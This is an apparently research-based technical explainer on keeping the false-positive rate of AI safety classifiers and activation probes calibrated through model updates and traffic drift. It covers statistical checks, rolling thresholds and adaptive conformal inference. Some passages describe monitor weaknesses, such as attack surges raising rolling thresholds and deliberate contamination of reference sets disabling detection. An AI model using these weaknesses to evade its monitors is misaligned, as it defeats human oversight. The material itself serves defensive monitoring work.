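The most direct check uses the benign items that were used to set the threshold. The operator scores them again with the new detector or the updated model and counts how many now reach the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 reached it before and 31 do now, the FPR has roughly tripled. The comparison is fairly precise because the items are the same both times, but for the same reason it can't detect a change in the traffic, so the operator also needs to score recent items.

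The count depends entirely on the few items near the top of the range. Shire and Kim propose an alternative, the estimated-rate check, which uses all 1,000 scores. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, μ₀ and σ₀, and after it, μ₁ and σ₁, and compares the areas above the threshold T under two normal curves:

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀).

Here Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above z. Shire and Kim average the ratio over five versions of the probe, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

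Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and before an update the benign scores had a mean of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold is 2.4 standard deviations above that mean, so if the scores were normally distributed, 0.82% of them would be above it. The table shows three possible updates.

| Benign scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Area above threshold | G |
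|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −3.0 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 0.82% | |
| Higher mean, wider spread | −2.4 | 1.6 | 1.88 | 3.04% | 3.7 |
| Lower mean, same spread | −3.6 | 1.5 | 2.80 | 0.26% | 0.31 |
| Lower mean, wider spread | −3.6 | 1.75 | 2.40 | 0.82% | 1.0 |

The check flags the first two cases. With the higher mean, the operator should expect about 3.7 times as many false alarms. With the lower mean and the same spread, the detector is more permissive than intended. In the last row, the two changes cancel at the threshold, so the check correctly flags nothing.

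If the true FPR before the update was 1%, the normal curve's estimate of 0.82% was slightly low, because real benign scores often have a heavier upper tail than the curve. The check divides one such estimate by another, which removes only part of the error.

### How the checks compare

Shire and Kim tested the checks on the 156 combinations of update and layer from their first set of comparisons. They called a combination damaged if its FPR, measured on benign prompts that the checks had not used, had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. Sensitivity is the share of damaged combinations that a check flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged ones that it does not flag.

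They also included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a standard test for any difference between two distributions. It compares the shares of old and new scores that fall below each possible value and takes the largest gap.

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to an invented run of 100 updates, 10 of which damage the threshold.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | Damaging updates flagged, of 10 | Harmless updates flagged, of 90 |
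|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| KS test | 96.6% | 54.3% | 9.7 | 41.1 |

The KS test detects slightly more of the damaging updates, but it also flags nearly half of the harmless ones. For example, in the last update of the worked example, the benign scores have a lower mean and a wider spread, so the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.16. With 1,000 scores on each side, the KS test flags any gap above about 0.06 at the 5% level. Most of the difference is in the middle of the range, among items that never scored close to the alarm threshold, and the FPR has not changed.

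Collecting more data would make this worse. With 100,000 scores on each side, a gap of 0.006 would be enough to trigger a KS alarm. The alarm also doesn't show whether false alarms have gone up or down.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* proposes a test for shifts that raise a predictive model's error, rather than for shifts of any kind. The test controls the false alarm rate as data arrives.

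Shire and Kim also tried average thresholded confidence, a method designed to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. At the cut they used, it caught only 47.9% of the damage, though it cleared more of the undamaged combinations than the estimated-rate check did. Across all cuts, it separated damaged from undamaged combinations slightly better than that check, with an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952, so a better cut might make it competitive. The AUROC-based rule for finding stale probes caught almost none of the damage.

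A direct count of false positives can misjudge whether a layer's FPR has risen enough to count as damage. Many of these errors are probably close calls. An operator who sees only the ten or twenty prompts that reach the threshold cannot distinguish a 2.1-fold rise, which counts as damage, from a 1.9-fold rise, which does not. The estimated-rate check did worst on the Qwen2.5 update, where the selected layer's FPR rose by a factor of 1.6. On average, it detected only one of the roughly three layers that met the damage criterion.

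The percentages are less certain than they look because the 156 combinations come from only nine comparisons and include many layers of the same models. Shire and Kim also give no uncertainty intervals. The estimated-rate check's sensitivity was 86.0% when they counted only the layer each probe would use, and 80.7% for small neural networks in place of linear probes.

On the researchers' own fine-tuned models, the check reached a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 98.8%. But removing the test prompts that had leaked into one training dataset lowered specificity on the six models fine-tuned for safety from 98.7% to 78.4%. The researchers tested a possible explanation for the drop and found it to be wrong.

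The check also gave many false alarms when Shire and Kim artificially shifted every score by the same amount. It caught 95.1% of the damage but cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged cases, and at least four in five of its false alarms followed a downward shift. Counting produced fewer false alarms there. A heavy upper tail is an obvious possible explanation, because the number of scores above the threshold then falls more slowly than a normal curve predicts, but one of the four predictions that Shire and Kim derived from it failed.

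With only 200 stored prompts, the estimated-rate check separated damaged from undamaged combinations better than counting did, probably because a 1% threshold leaves only two prompts to count. An operator with several thousand prompts has less reason to assume a normal curve. Both figures come from the same scores, so an operator can easily compute both and look more closely when they disagree.

### Reviewing random samples of live traffic

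Stored items give no information about today's users. To measure error rates on live traffic, the operator has to sample items at random and have someone judge whether each one is harmful. A random sample of flagged items gives an estimate of how many flags are wrong, while a random sample of unflagged items gives an estimate of how many harmful items the detector missed.

Let F be the flag rate, u the share of flagged items that reviewers judge harmful, and v the share of unflagged items that they judge harmful. Then

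FPR = F(1 − u) / (F(1 − u) + (1 − F)(1 − v)),

TPR = Fu / (Fu + (1 − F)v).

In the example, 6.5% of flagged items are harmful. If reviewers read 400 of the day's 10,690 alarms, they should find about 26 harmful items and 374 benign ones. With sampling error, u, the harmful share of flagged items, could be between about 4% and 9%, which is a wide range for estimating how many attacks the detector catches. The same reviews put the FPR between 0.97% and 1.03%. This range is narrow because nearly all the alarms are false whether u is 4% or 9%.

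The TPR is much harder to estimate because it depends on v. The detector misses 300 harmful items a day among 989,310 unflagged ones, or about one in 3,300. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged items, there is a 74% chance that they find nothing harmful. The operator could then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that v is below 0.3%, which allows for almost 3,000 missed items a day and a TPR as low as 19%, when the true TPR is 70%. To find ten missed items, the reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged items, which would take 1,100 hours at two minutes each.

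Reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly call one benign item in 1,000 harmful, their mistakes among the unflagged items will outnumber the harmful items the detector missed by three to one.

An automated judge can reduce the amount of human review needed. The tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, for the Python package glide-py, simulates 50 weeks of chatbot conversations, some of which contain hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A judge rates every conversation, people review a random sample each week, and the monitor raises an alarm if the hallucination rate exceeds a set level. Such prediction-powered methods take the judge's average rating over all conversations and correct it by the average difference between the human and judge ratings on the reviewed ones. If the judge is good, the estimate is more precise than one from the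 reviewed sample alone. For a problem as rare as missed harm, however, reviewers would still need to come across some missed items to learn how often the judge overlooks them.

Reviewers can find more problems per hour if they start with the highest-scoring items. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend this for a monitor that detects when AI agents quietly leave tasks unfinished, because most of its alarms are false when failures are rare. But items chosen by rank are not a random sample, so the share of failures among them does not estimate either error rate. To find problems efficiently and still estimate error rates, an operator can sample high-scoring items more heavily and then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

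An operator can measure lost detection with less reading by keeping a canary set of labelled harmful items and scoring it after each update.

### How many items reveal a doubling

If the FPR is 1%, the detector should flag about ten items in a sample of 1,000 benign ones, with a standard deviation of about three. If the operator raises an alarm when the count reaches 16, the alarm will occur about 5% of the time when the FPR is unchanged and about 85% of the time when it has doubled.

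The table gives the number of benign items needed for a 90% chance of detecting each change. The second column is for a single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The third column uses a stricter limit of three standard deviations, which suits daily checks.

| Change in FPR | Single check, 5% false-alarm chance | Repeated check, three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,200 | 2,300 |
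| 1% to 0.5% | 2,600 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 12,000 | 23,000 |

Noticing that the FPR has halved takes more than twice as many items as noticing that it has doubled, because the count of false positives is already small and falls by only half. A detector that has become too permissive can therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that has become too strict, even when the operator measures the FPR directly.

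If almost all live traffic is benign, the operator can draw 2,300 items at random and ask reviewers to read only those the detector flagged, which is about 25 items when the FPR is 1% and 48 when it has doubled. The operator can count the rest as benign, because the few missed attacks among them hardly affect the total number of benign items.

### Daily checks without constant alarms

A test at the 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. If the operator runs it daily on fresh items, that comes to about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Staff who have investigated several of these will probably take the next one less seriously. (Scoring the same stored items every day with an unchanged detector avoids this, but only because it gives the same answer every day.)

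One solution is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so for a 5% chance of any false alarm in 30 days, each daily test uses a level of 0.17%. A control chart works similarly. The operator plots the daily rate and investigates only when it is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. With 1,000 benign items a day and an FPR of 1%, the operator investigates a high count when 20 or more items are flagged, which happens by chance about one day in 300. If the FPR doubles, the count reaches 20 on about half of all days, so the operator usually detects the change within two or three days.

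However, the operator has to set the limits around the detector's actual FPR. A threshold chosen from 1,000 benign items to meet a 1% target can easily have an FPR of 1.4%. A chart centred on the target will then show a count of 20 or more about one day in 13, even though nothing has changed since the threshold was set. Flags also arrive in bursts when one user sends many similar messages, which makes the daily count vary more than these calculations assume.

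A chart that treats each day separately wastes information, since 17 flagged items three days running is stronger evidence than 17 once. Sequential tests accumulate evidence across days. To test whether an FPR of 1% has doubled, start with the number 1. Multiply it by 2 for each benign item that the detector flags, and by 0.98/0.99 for each one it does not. These factors are the ratios of the two probabilities, 2% to 1% and 98% to 99%. If the FPR is still 1%, the average factor is

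0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the product has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs and however often anyone looks at it. Schirmer and colleagues describe E-valuator, an earlier method that applies the same inequality to a detector's scores as a single output unfolds. With an FPR of 2% from the start, the product reaches 20 after roughly 800 benign items.

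The guarantee makes changes slow to detect in long-running services. While the FPR stays at 1%, the product shrinks towards zero, and after 100,000 items at that rate it is so small that detecting a doubling of the FPR would take tens of thousands of items. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by tracking the logarithm of the product and never letting the logarithm fall below zero. The chart then reacts quickly no matter when the FPR changes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. With the alarm level set at log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, false alarms are on average at least a million benign items apart, and a doubling takes about 3,500 items to detect.

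*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) monitors safety classifiers with running sums of this type. It tracks events at two points on the score scale, 0.5 and 0.95, and sets the alarm levels by simulation instead of by formula. It estimates the normal rates from the first 2,000 items of a stream and uses 4,000 simulated streams of 19,000 items to measure how often each alarm level would be crossed by chance. The design allows a 30% chance of a false alarm over those 19,000 items. That may suit a small service, but a service that handles a million items a day would reach 19,000 in under half an hour, so it would have to monitor only a sample or set a much lower false-alarm rate.

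Off-the-shelf drift detectors can do much worse. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran five of them repeatedly on tabular data. One was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share with a reference. It raised false alarms on about 30 of 30 days when each batch had 50 to 100 items, but almost none when batches had more than about 200.

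Sampling noise is a likely reason. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives a batch of n items an average PSI of about 9/n. That is 0.18 for 50 items and 0.045 for 200, while common alarm levels are 0.1 and 0.2. Monitoring many features at once further raises the chance that at least one triggers an alarm.

A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss most real changes. Another method in the study, maximum mean discrepancy, raised very few false alarms at its default settings but detected almost none of the changes the researchers introduced. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms across the detectors but often made them miss real changes.

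*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* reports few false alarms and detection rates of up to 90% for the KS test, but also persistent fluctuations across batch sizes. Shire and Kim found that the same test flagged nearly half of harmless updates, but the two studies define false alarms differently. The workshop study counts an alarm as false if the data has not changed. A model update nearly always changes the scores, so the KS test is right to detect a change, but Shire and Kim count the alarm as false when the change did not matter at the threshold.

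### Error rates for different groups of users

An overall FPR of 1% can hide a much higher FPR for a small group. Suppose biologists send 0.5% of a service's benign traffic and the detector flags 5% of their messages. An update then raises that rate to 30%. A biologist who sends 20 messages a day now has six flagged instead of one. The overall FPR rises only from 1% to 1.125%, which is too little for any of the checks above to raise an alarm.

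Biologists are a realistic example of harmless users whom a detector might flag, because their ordinary vocabulary overlaps with that of people trying to make weapons. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied activation probes that score an exchange token by token as the model writes, and found that a few alarming words could push a harmless exchange over the threshold. One probe flagged a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases. Others gave high scores to a passage about using robots to handle bacterial samples. Adding harmless scientific text to the training data, as earlier developers had done, did not solve the problem.

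He et al. did not report the FPR for each group of users, but their tests on chemical weapons provide something similar. They compared the same set of harmful exchanges with several benign sets, using a version of AUROC that covers only FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The older probe is Cunningham et al.'s design. The newer one averages the eight highest-scoring stretches of text, so that a single word has less influence.

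| Benign set | Older probe | Newer probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat messages on subjects other than chemistry | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| WildChat messages about chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |
| MMLU science questions | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The harmful exchanges are the same for both sets of WildChat messages, so the 20-point gap must come from the benign ones. Benign messages about chemistry get higher scores, which overlap more with those of the harmful exchanges. A threshold set on general traffic would therefore flag a larger share of them. The newer probe improved both figures by about four points, so the gap stayed the same. Exam questions caused almost no errors, so an operator who used MMLU to check whether scientists were being flagged unfairly would have missed the problem.

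In a separate test, He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, around 64 words associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these than on the standard biology tests, as did a fine-tuned language model that classified the text, which suggests that the problem is not specific to probes. The researchers acknowledge that the newer probe still does worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

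Error rates can also differ between users by language. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a guard model fine-tuned for a local linguistic context. Its developers included the false positive rate among their main measures because false positives in their deployment had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs.

An operator rarely knows a user's profession, but can usually divide traffic by topic, language or customer. Each group needs its own sample. A group with a high FPR needs a smaller sample. For example, about 220 benign items give a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in a single check. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per round even if nothing has changed. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each group's test to 0.25%, which requires a larger sample.

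## Adjusting the threshold continuously from live traffic

An operator who resets the threshold only at releases, or only when a check raises an alarm, depends on somebody noticing that the traffic has changed. Recalculating the threshold automatically from recent scores removes that dependence. If a group of security students joins the service and their harmless questions score higher than usual, the threshold rises within hours and false alarms fall back. This is most attractive to a company that runs one detector for hundreds of customers, because each customer's traffic drifts in its own way and nobody can watch all of it.

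Continuous adjustment is difficult because live traffic is unlabeled. The operator wants a threshold that flags 1% of benign items, but the recent scores come from a mix of benign and harmful items.

### Rolling quantiles

The simplest method keeps a window of recent scores, say the last 100,000. Every hour, the system sorts these scores and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.

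A longer window makes the threshold steadier but slower to react. At a million items a day, a window of 1,000 items covers less than a minute and a half, and the threshold would fluctuate by chance because it depends on only ten scores. A window of 100,000 covers about two and a half hours. Suppose that in the example with normal distributions, every benign score suddenly rises by 0.5. The FPR jumps from 1% to 3.4%, falls to about 1.6% once half the window consists of new scores, and returns to 1% once all of it does.

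In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds of this kind on detectors of cyberattacks on industrial plants, not detectors of harmful AI outputs. At a water-treatment testbed, normal operation had drifted so far from the training data that one detector's original threshold flagged about 80% of normal readings. A trailing 99th-percentile threshold cut that to 3.3% and still caught 71.1% of attack readings. With another detector on the same data, the trailing threshold flagged 10.4% of normal readings and caught only 16.4% of attack readings.

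A rolling quantile holds the flag rate at 1%, not the FPR. The table shows the difference in the example where benign scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3,1). In every row, the threshold flags exactly 1% of all traffic.

| Harmful share of traffic | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.35 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% |

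While the harmful share is well below the flag rate, the method has little effect on the TPR. Even a fivefold rise in that share, from 0.1% to 0.5%, lowers the TPR by only four points. Once harmful items outnumber the available flags, the TPR cannot exceed the flag rate divided by the harmful share, however good the detector is. In the last row that limit is 20%, so a service with a million items a day would miss about 40,000 harmful items and still raise 10,000 alarms, the same number as on a day with few attacks. The threshold becomes more permissive as attacks become more common, which is the wrong direction, and the alarm count can't reveal this because the method keeps it constant.

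Shi and colleagues saw the same effect during a ten-hour attack. They replaced each score with its percentile among the scores in a trailing 12-hour window, so a fixed percentile cut-off acts as a rolling threshold. For three of the five detectors, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.22 because the window filled with scores from the attack. When they left that attack out of the evaluation, AUROC rose slightly instead.

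An obvious precaution is to pause updates while alarms are unusually frequent. Shi and colleagues tried this on a related method that re-estimates normal behaviour from recent data. For one detector, AUROC was 0.814 with no updates, 0.771 with hourly updates, and 0.802 with pauses. For another, the long attack became part of the estimate of normal behaviour despite the pauses.

### Dropping flagged items from the window

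When harm is rare, leaving flagged items out of the window doesn't solve the problem either. Although flagged items are the most likely to be harmful, most of them are benign, so dropping them mainly removes the highest-scoring benign items, which are the ones that should determine the threshold.

The error compounds. To see how, ignore the few harmful items and suppose that the threshold correctly flags the top 1% of benign traffic. The operator drops those items and takes the 99th percentile of the rest. The new threshold has 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of benign traffic below it, so the FPR is now 1.99%. In the next period the detector flags 1.99% of benign items, the operator drops them, and the 99th percentile of the remainder has 0.99 × 98.01%, or 97.03%, of benign traffic below it. The FPR is 2.97%. After n re-sets,

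FPR = 1 − 0.99^(n + 1).

After ten re-sets the FPR is 10.5%, and after thirty it is 26.8%. An operator who re-sets the threshold daily would flag half of all harmless traffic within ten weeks, even though neither the detector nor the traffic had changed.

To avoid this, reviewers can judge the flagged items, or a random sample of them, and return the harmless ones to the window. If the detector flags 10,000 items a day and reviewers read a random 500, each item they find harmless can count as 20. Some established methods do exclude flagged values, including two that Shi and colleagues mention, SPOT and DSPOT, which fit thresholds to the extreme values of a data stream. The formula above does not apply directly to these methods because they model the tail instead of recomputing a percentile, but an operator who adopts one should still check its FPR on items that the detector did not select.

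### Carrying a rank across an update

Quantile transfer uses unlabelled traffic to adjust the threshold after a model update. Shire and Kim tested it on the same probes, which score prompts. Suppose an operator has 1,000 recent prompts, 990 benign and ten harmful, but doesn't know which are which. The old threshold flags 14 of them, about ten benign and four harmful. The operator runs the same 1,000 prompts through the updated model and sets the new threshold to flag the 14 that now score highest.

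Setting the new threshold to flag as many prompts as the old one did is slightly better than flagging the top 1%. The old threshold had the right FPR, and the number of prompts it flagged already included the harmful ones it caught. If the update leaves the detector about as good at ranking prompts, and the harmful share stays the same, flagging the same number should give about the same FPR. In the first nine comparisons, with 1% of the traffic harmful before and after the update, Shire and Kim found an FPR between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target, which is nearly as close as resetting the threshold on prompts known to be benign.

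The result depends on the share of harmful prompts staying the same. When Shire and Kim raised it from 1% before the update to 5% afterwards, the FPR fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target. The same probes' TPR fell from 37–42% before the update to 20.5–22.9% on Aegis, and from about 70% to about 32% on WildGuardMix.

The limited number of flags explains most of this. With 50 harmful prompts in 1,000 and only 14 flags, the detector can catch at most 28% of the harmful prompts, and some flags still go to benign ones. At a harmful share of 25%, the limit would be 5.6%, and the measured TPR on Aegis was between 3.7% and 5.0%. The detector still ranked harmful prompts above most benign ones, but it missed them because the rule had fixed the number of flags before the attacks increased.

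A jump from 1% to 5% would be extreme for a large public chatbot, but a small customer's traffic could change that much when a single user starts experimenting. The change can also happen without an attack on the threshold. An operator who collects the first sample during a quiet week and the second during a busy one will get the wrong threshold, and cannot tell from the unlabelled scores alone whether the model or the users caused the difference.

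### Adaptive conformal inference

Both methods above would work better if the system learned which of its flags were mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference uses that information. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for forecasts that give a range of values, such as a range for a stock's volatility tomorrow. A forecast is wrong when the true value falls outside the range. For a detector, the corresponding error is a false alarm on a benign item.

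The method keeps the real target, α, and a working target, αₜ, which changes over time. For each benign item, the system

1. sets the threshold so that a share αₜ of a set of benign reference scores lies above it;
2. records errₜ as 1 if the detector flags the item and 0 if it does not;
3. updates the working target by the rule αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here γ is the step size. A false alarm lowers the working target, which raises the threshold and makes the next false alarm less likely. Each benign item that passes raises the working target slightly. With α at 1%, 99 passes offset one false alarm, so the working target stops drifting only when the detector flags 1% of benign items.

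The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the traffic. If the working target falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, the detector flags nothing, and the working target can only rise. If it goes above one, the detector flags everything and the working target can only fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T benign items gives

αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of false alarms),

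where αT in the brackets is the target multiplied by T. Since the left side is bounded, the number of false alarms can never stray far from its target. Gibbs and Candès derive the bound

|FPR over T items − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

Their experiments used a γ of 0.005 and a target of 10%. With the same γ and a target of 1%, the bound is 199/T, so the average FPR is certain to be within 0.1 percentage points of its target after 199,000 benign items, even if the users or the model change completely during that time.

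But that step size would be too large for a 1% target. One false alarm lowers the working target from 1% to 0.505%, and a second in quick succession lowers it to 0.01%. A third lowers it to −0.485%, and the detector then flags nothing until another 97 benign items have passed, so any attack during that time gets through. A γ of 0.0001 would prevent these gaps, but the bound would require nearly ten million items for the same precision.

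The guarantee covers only the average, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A threshold that flagged nothing for 99,000 items and everything for the next 1,000 would still flag exactly 1% on average. In their follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès discuss the criticism that the method may succeed by alternating between errors in opposite directions without ever finding the right setting. They also acknowledge that its performance depends heavily on γ, which should be larger when conditions change faster, though nobody knows the rate of change in advance.

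Gibbs and Candès's revised method runs several copies with different step sizes and, at each point, picks one at random, favouring those that have done well recently. After an abrupt change, it can switch to a larger step. They tested it on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts. It adapted well, and they found no sign of the swings.

The true value of a stock price or case count becomes known soon after the forecast, but a detector's operator never automatically learns whether an item was benign. Someone therefore has to review at least the flagged items. At an FPR of 1%, the example service produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Running the method on a random sample of 10,000 items a day would leave about 100 flagged items to review, but collecting the 199,000 items in the bound would then take 20 days.

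If an operator skipped the reviews and counted every flag as a false alarm, the method would control the share of all traffic flagged, and a rise in attacks would push the threshold up just as it does with a rolling quantile. Slow reviews also delay changes to the threshold, because the method cannot count a false alarm until somebody has identified it as one.

### Adapting after a shift detector fires

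*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a system designed to adapt without new labels. It monitors a classifier's scores and adjusts the classifier's decisions only after detecting a change in the scores. Leong tested it on four classifiers, all scoring prompts rather than replies: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, that Leong fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts.

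The shift detector uses the KS test to compare a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set its alarm level using 50 simulated streams of benign prompts. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections, such as paraphrased harmful prompts, known jailbreaks or prompts with adversarial suffixes.

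In 86.8% of 800 runs, the first alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change raised no alarm. Every stream with a change eventually set off the detector, so the remaining runs all had a false alarm, either before the change or in the unchanged stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. With Llama Guard, it was 27.9 prompts for a shift towards adversarial suffixes and 93.9 for a shift towards harmful prompts written in Singlish.

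The traffic before the change was benign and the traffic after it was mostly harmful, so these alarms usually meant that attacks had started. They don't show that a threshold needs adjusting. Leong states that the test measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. A system that responded by recalculating its threshold as a quantile of the latest scores would have fitted the threshold to attack traffic.

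Leong's adaptation instead produces a set of plausible labels for each prompt, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and abstains unless the set has exactly one label. The target coverage, meaning how often the set contains the true label, is 90%. After an alarm, the system trains a simple classifier to tell the internal representations of old and new prompts apart. It then gives more weight to the calibration prompts that look most like the new ones, with weights limited to between 0.1 and 10, and recalculates the cut-off. The table shows the coverage when the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful ones.

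| Classifier | Before the change | After, no adaptation | After, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

For three of the four classifiers, adaptation had almost no effect. Their representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it was easy to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration prompt therefore looked completely unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights have nearly the same effect as no weights. The system gave no warning that the step had failed.

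Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before computing the weights raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the failure returned for both models. Leong did not measure coverage with the compressed representations on the other kinds of prompt.

Even the successful cases do not clearly show better detection. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the new ones counted as harmful, which violated the method's assumption that only the mix of prompts changes. A prediction set containing both labels always includes the true one, and Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. Leong also did not test adaptive conformal inference, leaving it for future work. No study discussed here has run adaptive conformal inference on a detector of harmful AI outputs, so the case for using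 it there rests on its mathematics and on forecasting experiments.

Ordinary variety in benign traffic also caused false alarms. With DeBERTa, the shift detector's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on benign prompts from one dataset and 23.4% on a mixture that added general conversation, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. Setting the alarm level on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. For long-running services, Leong recommends a rolling reference, so that gradual harmless changes don't keep setting off alarms. But a rolling reference would also absorb gradual harmful changes.

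Leong also warns that real traffic is correlated over time because it includes long conversations and sudden spikes of interest. The alarm limits, however, assume that the order of the items carries no information. Leong advises sampling from independent sessions and treating alarms as a reason for someone to look, not as a trigger for automatic enforcement.

The same warning applies to a rolling threshold. If conversations average 20 messages, a window of 1,000 messages contains only about 50 conversations. One long, harmless discussion of toxicology could supply all ten of the scores that determine a 1% threshold, which would raise it for everyone else. Taking one message per conversation, or limiting the number of messages from each account, would prevent that.

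### Harmful items in the reference

A threshold learned from stored or live items is only as reliable as those items. Only the ten highest of 1,000 scores decide a 1% threshold, so a few high-scoring harmful items that slip in through careless labelling affect it disproportionately.

The damage from harmful items in the reference depends on their scores. In the example with normal distributions, ten typical harmful items among 1,000 would lower the TPR from 75% to about 63%. If the ten were the most blatant ones, they would occupy all ten top places, and the detector would catch almost nothing. Collecting more data from the same source does not help, because if 1% of the items are harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains 1,000 of them, again enough to fill every place above the threshold. With a stricter target of 0.1%, a tenth of that share would do the same damage.

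Contamination can also be deliberate, and Shire and Kim found that it could disable thresholds set from live traffic as well as those set from stored prompts.

The first defence is a curated reference, which reviewers can check without reading every item. The 50 highest-scoring items in 1,000 include every score that could plausibly set a 1% threshold. Reviewers should remove an item only if it is harmful. If they also remove harmless items that look suspicious, they will repeat the error of dropping flagged items, and the FPR will rise with every re-set.

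The operator should also restrict who can add to the reference. It can hold items from live traffic in a separate store until someone has checked them, and log every addition so that it can undo a bad one. This review slows updates somewhat, but without it every user of the service can influence the threshold.

Finally, the operator can limit how far the threshold may move without approval, for example by letting it follow live traffic only while its FPR on the curated reference stays between 0.5% and 2%. In the example with normal distributions, this keeps the threshold between 2.05 and 2.58. Even if attacks rose to 5% of traffic, the TPR would not fall below 66%, whereas an unrestricted rolling quantile would let it fall to 20%. The limits should apply to the total distance from the last approved threshold, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

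Such limits will sometimes block a justified change. If benign scores in live traffic really rose by 0.5, the right threshold would be 2.83, and stopping at 2.58 would leave the FPR at about 1.9%. When the threshold reaches the limit, the system should hold it there and notify someone, who can read a sample of recent high-scoring items to see whether they come from new users or an attack.

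## Whether a restored false-positive rate restores detection

An operator can restore the target FPR using benign data alone, but that data gives no information about the TPR. Responses to drift differ most in their effect on the TPR. An operator who re-sets the threshold accepts whatever detection rate the new scores allow at the target FPR, while one who repairs the scores hopes to recover the detection rate of the old scores.

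### Detection after a re-set

The example with normal distributions, where a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign items, shows why benign scores cannot establish whether restoring the false-positive rate restores detection. The table shows updates that raise benign and harmful scores by different amounts.

| Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | TPR at old threshold | TPR after re-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
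| No change | No change | 0.983 | 75% | 75% |
| Add 0.5 | Add 0.8 | 0.990 | 93% | 83% |
| Add 0.5 | Add 0.5 | 0.983 | 88% | 75% |
| Add 0.5 | Add 0.2 | 0.972 | 81% | 65% |

In each of the last three rows, the FPR rises to 3.4% and a re-set moves the threshold to 2.83. An operator who has scored only benign items can't tell these rows apart, because only the harmful scores differ. After the re-set, detection depends on how far the harmful scores moved relative to the benign ones.

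Shire and Kim measured the TPR after resetting the threshold in their first nine comparisons, all with probes that score prompts. The TPR fell most after the update from the Mistral base model to its instruct version. On Aegis prompts, it fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the reset. On WildGuardMix prompts, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%, although AUROC had fallen by only 0.004. If the example service had the same drop as on WildGuardMix, it would miss 87 more of its 1,000 harmful items a day, while the number of false alarms would be back to normal. In the other seven comparisons, the TPR stayed close to its earlier level or rose above it.

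For these updates, resetting the threshold recovered most or all of the original detection but lost the extra detections that the misplaced threshold had produced.

Shire and Kim do not report the true-positive rate after resetting the threshold for the update that failed open. Detection after a reset is also likely to be worse where an update damages the detector's ranking of examples, as fine-tuning did to many of Duan's probes.

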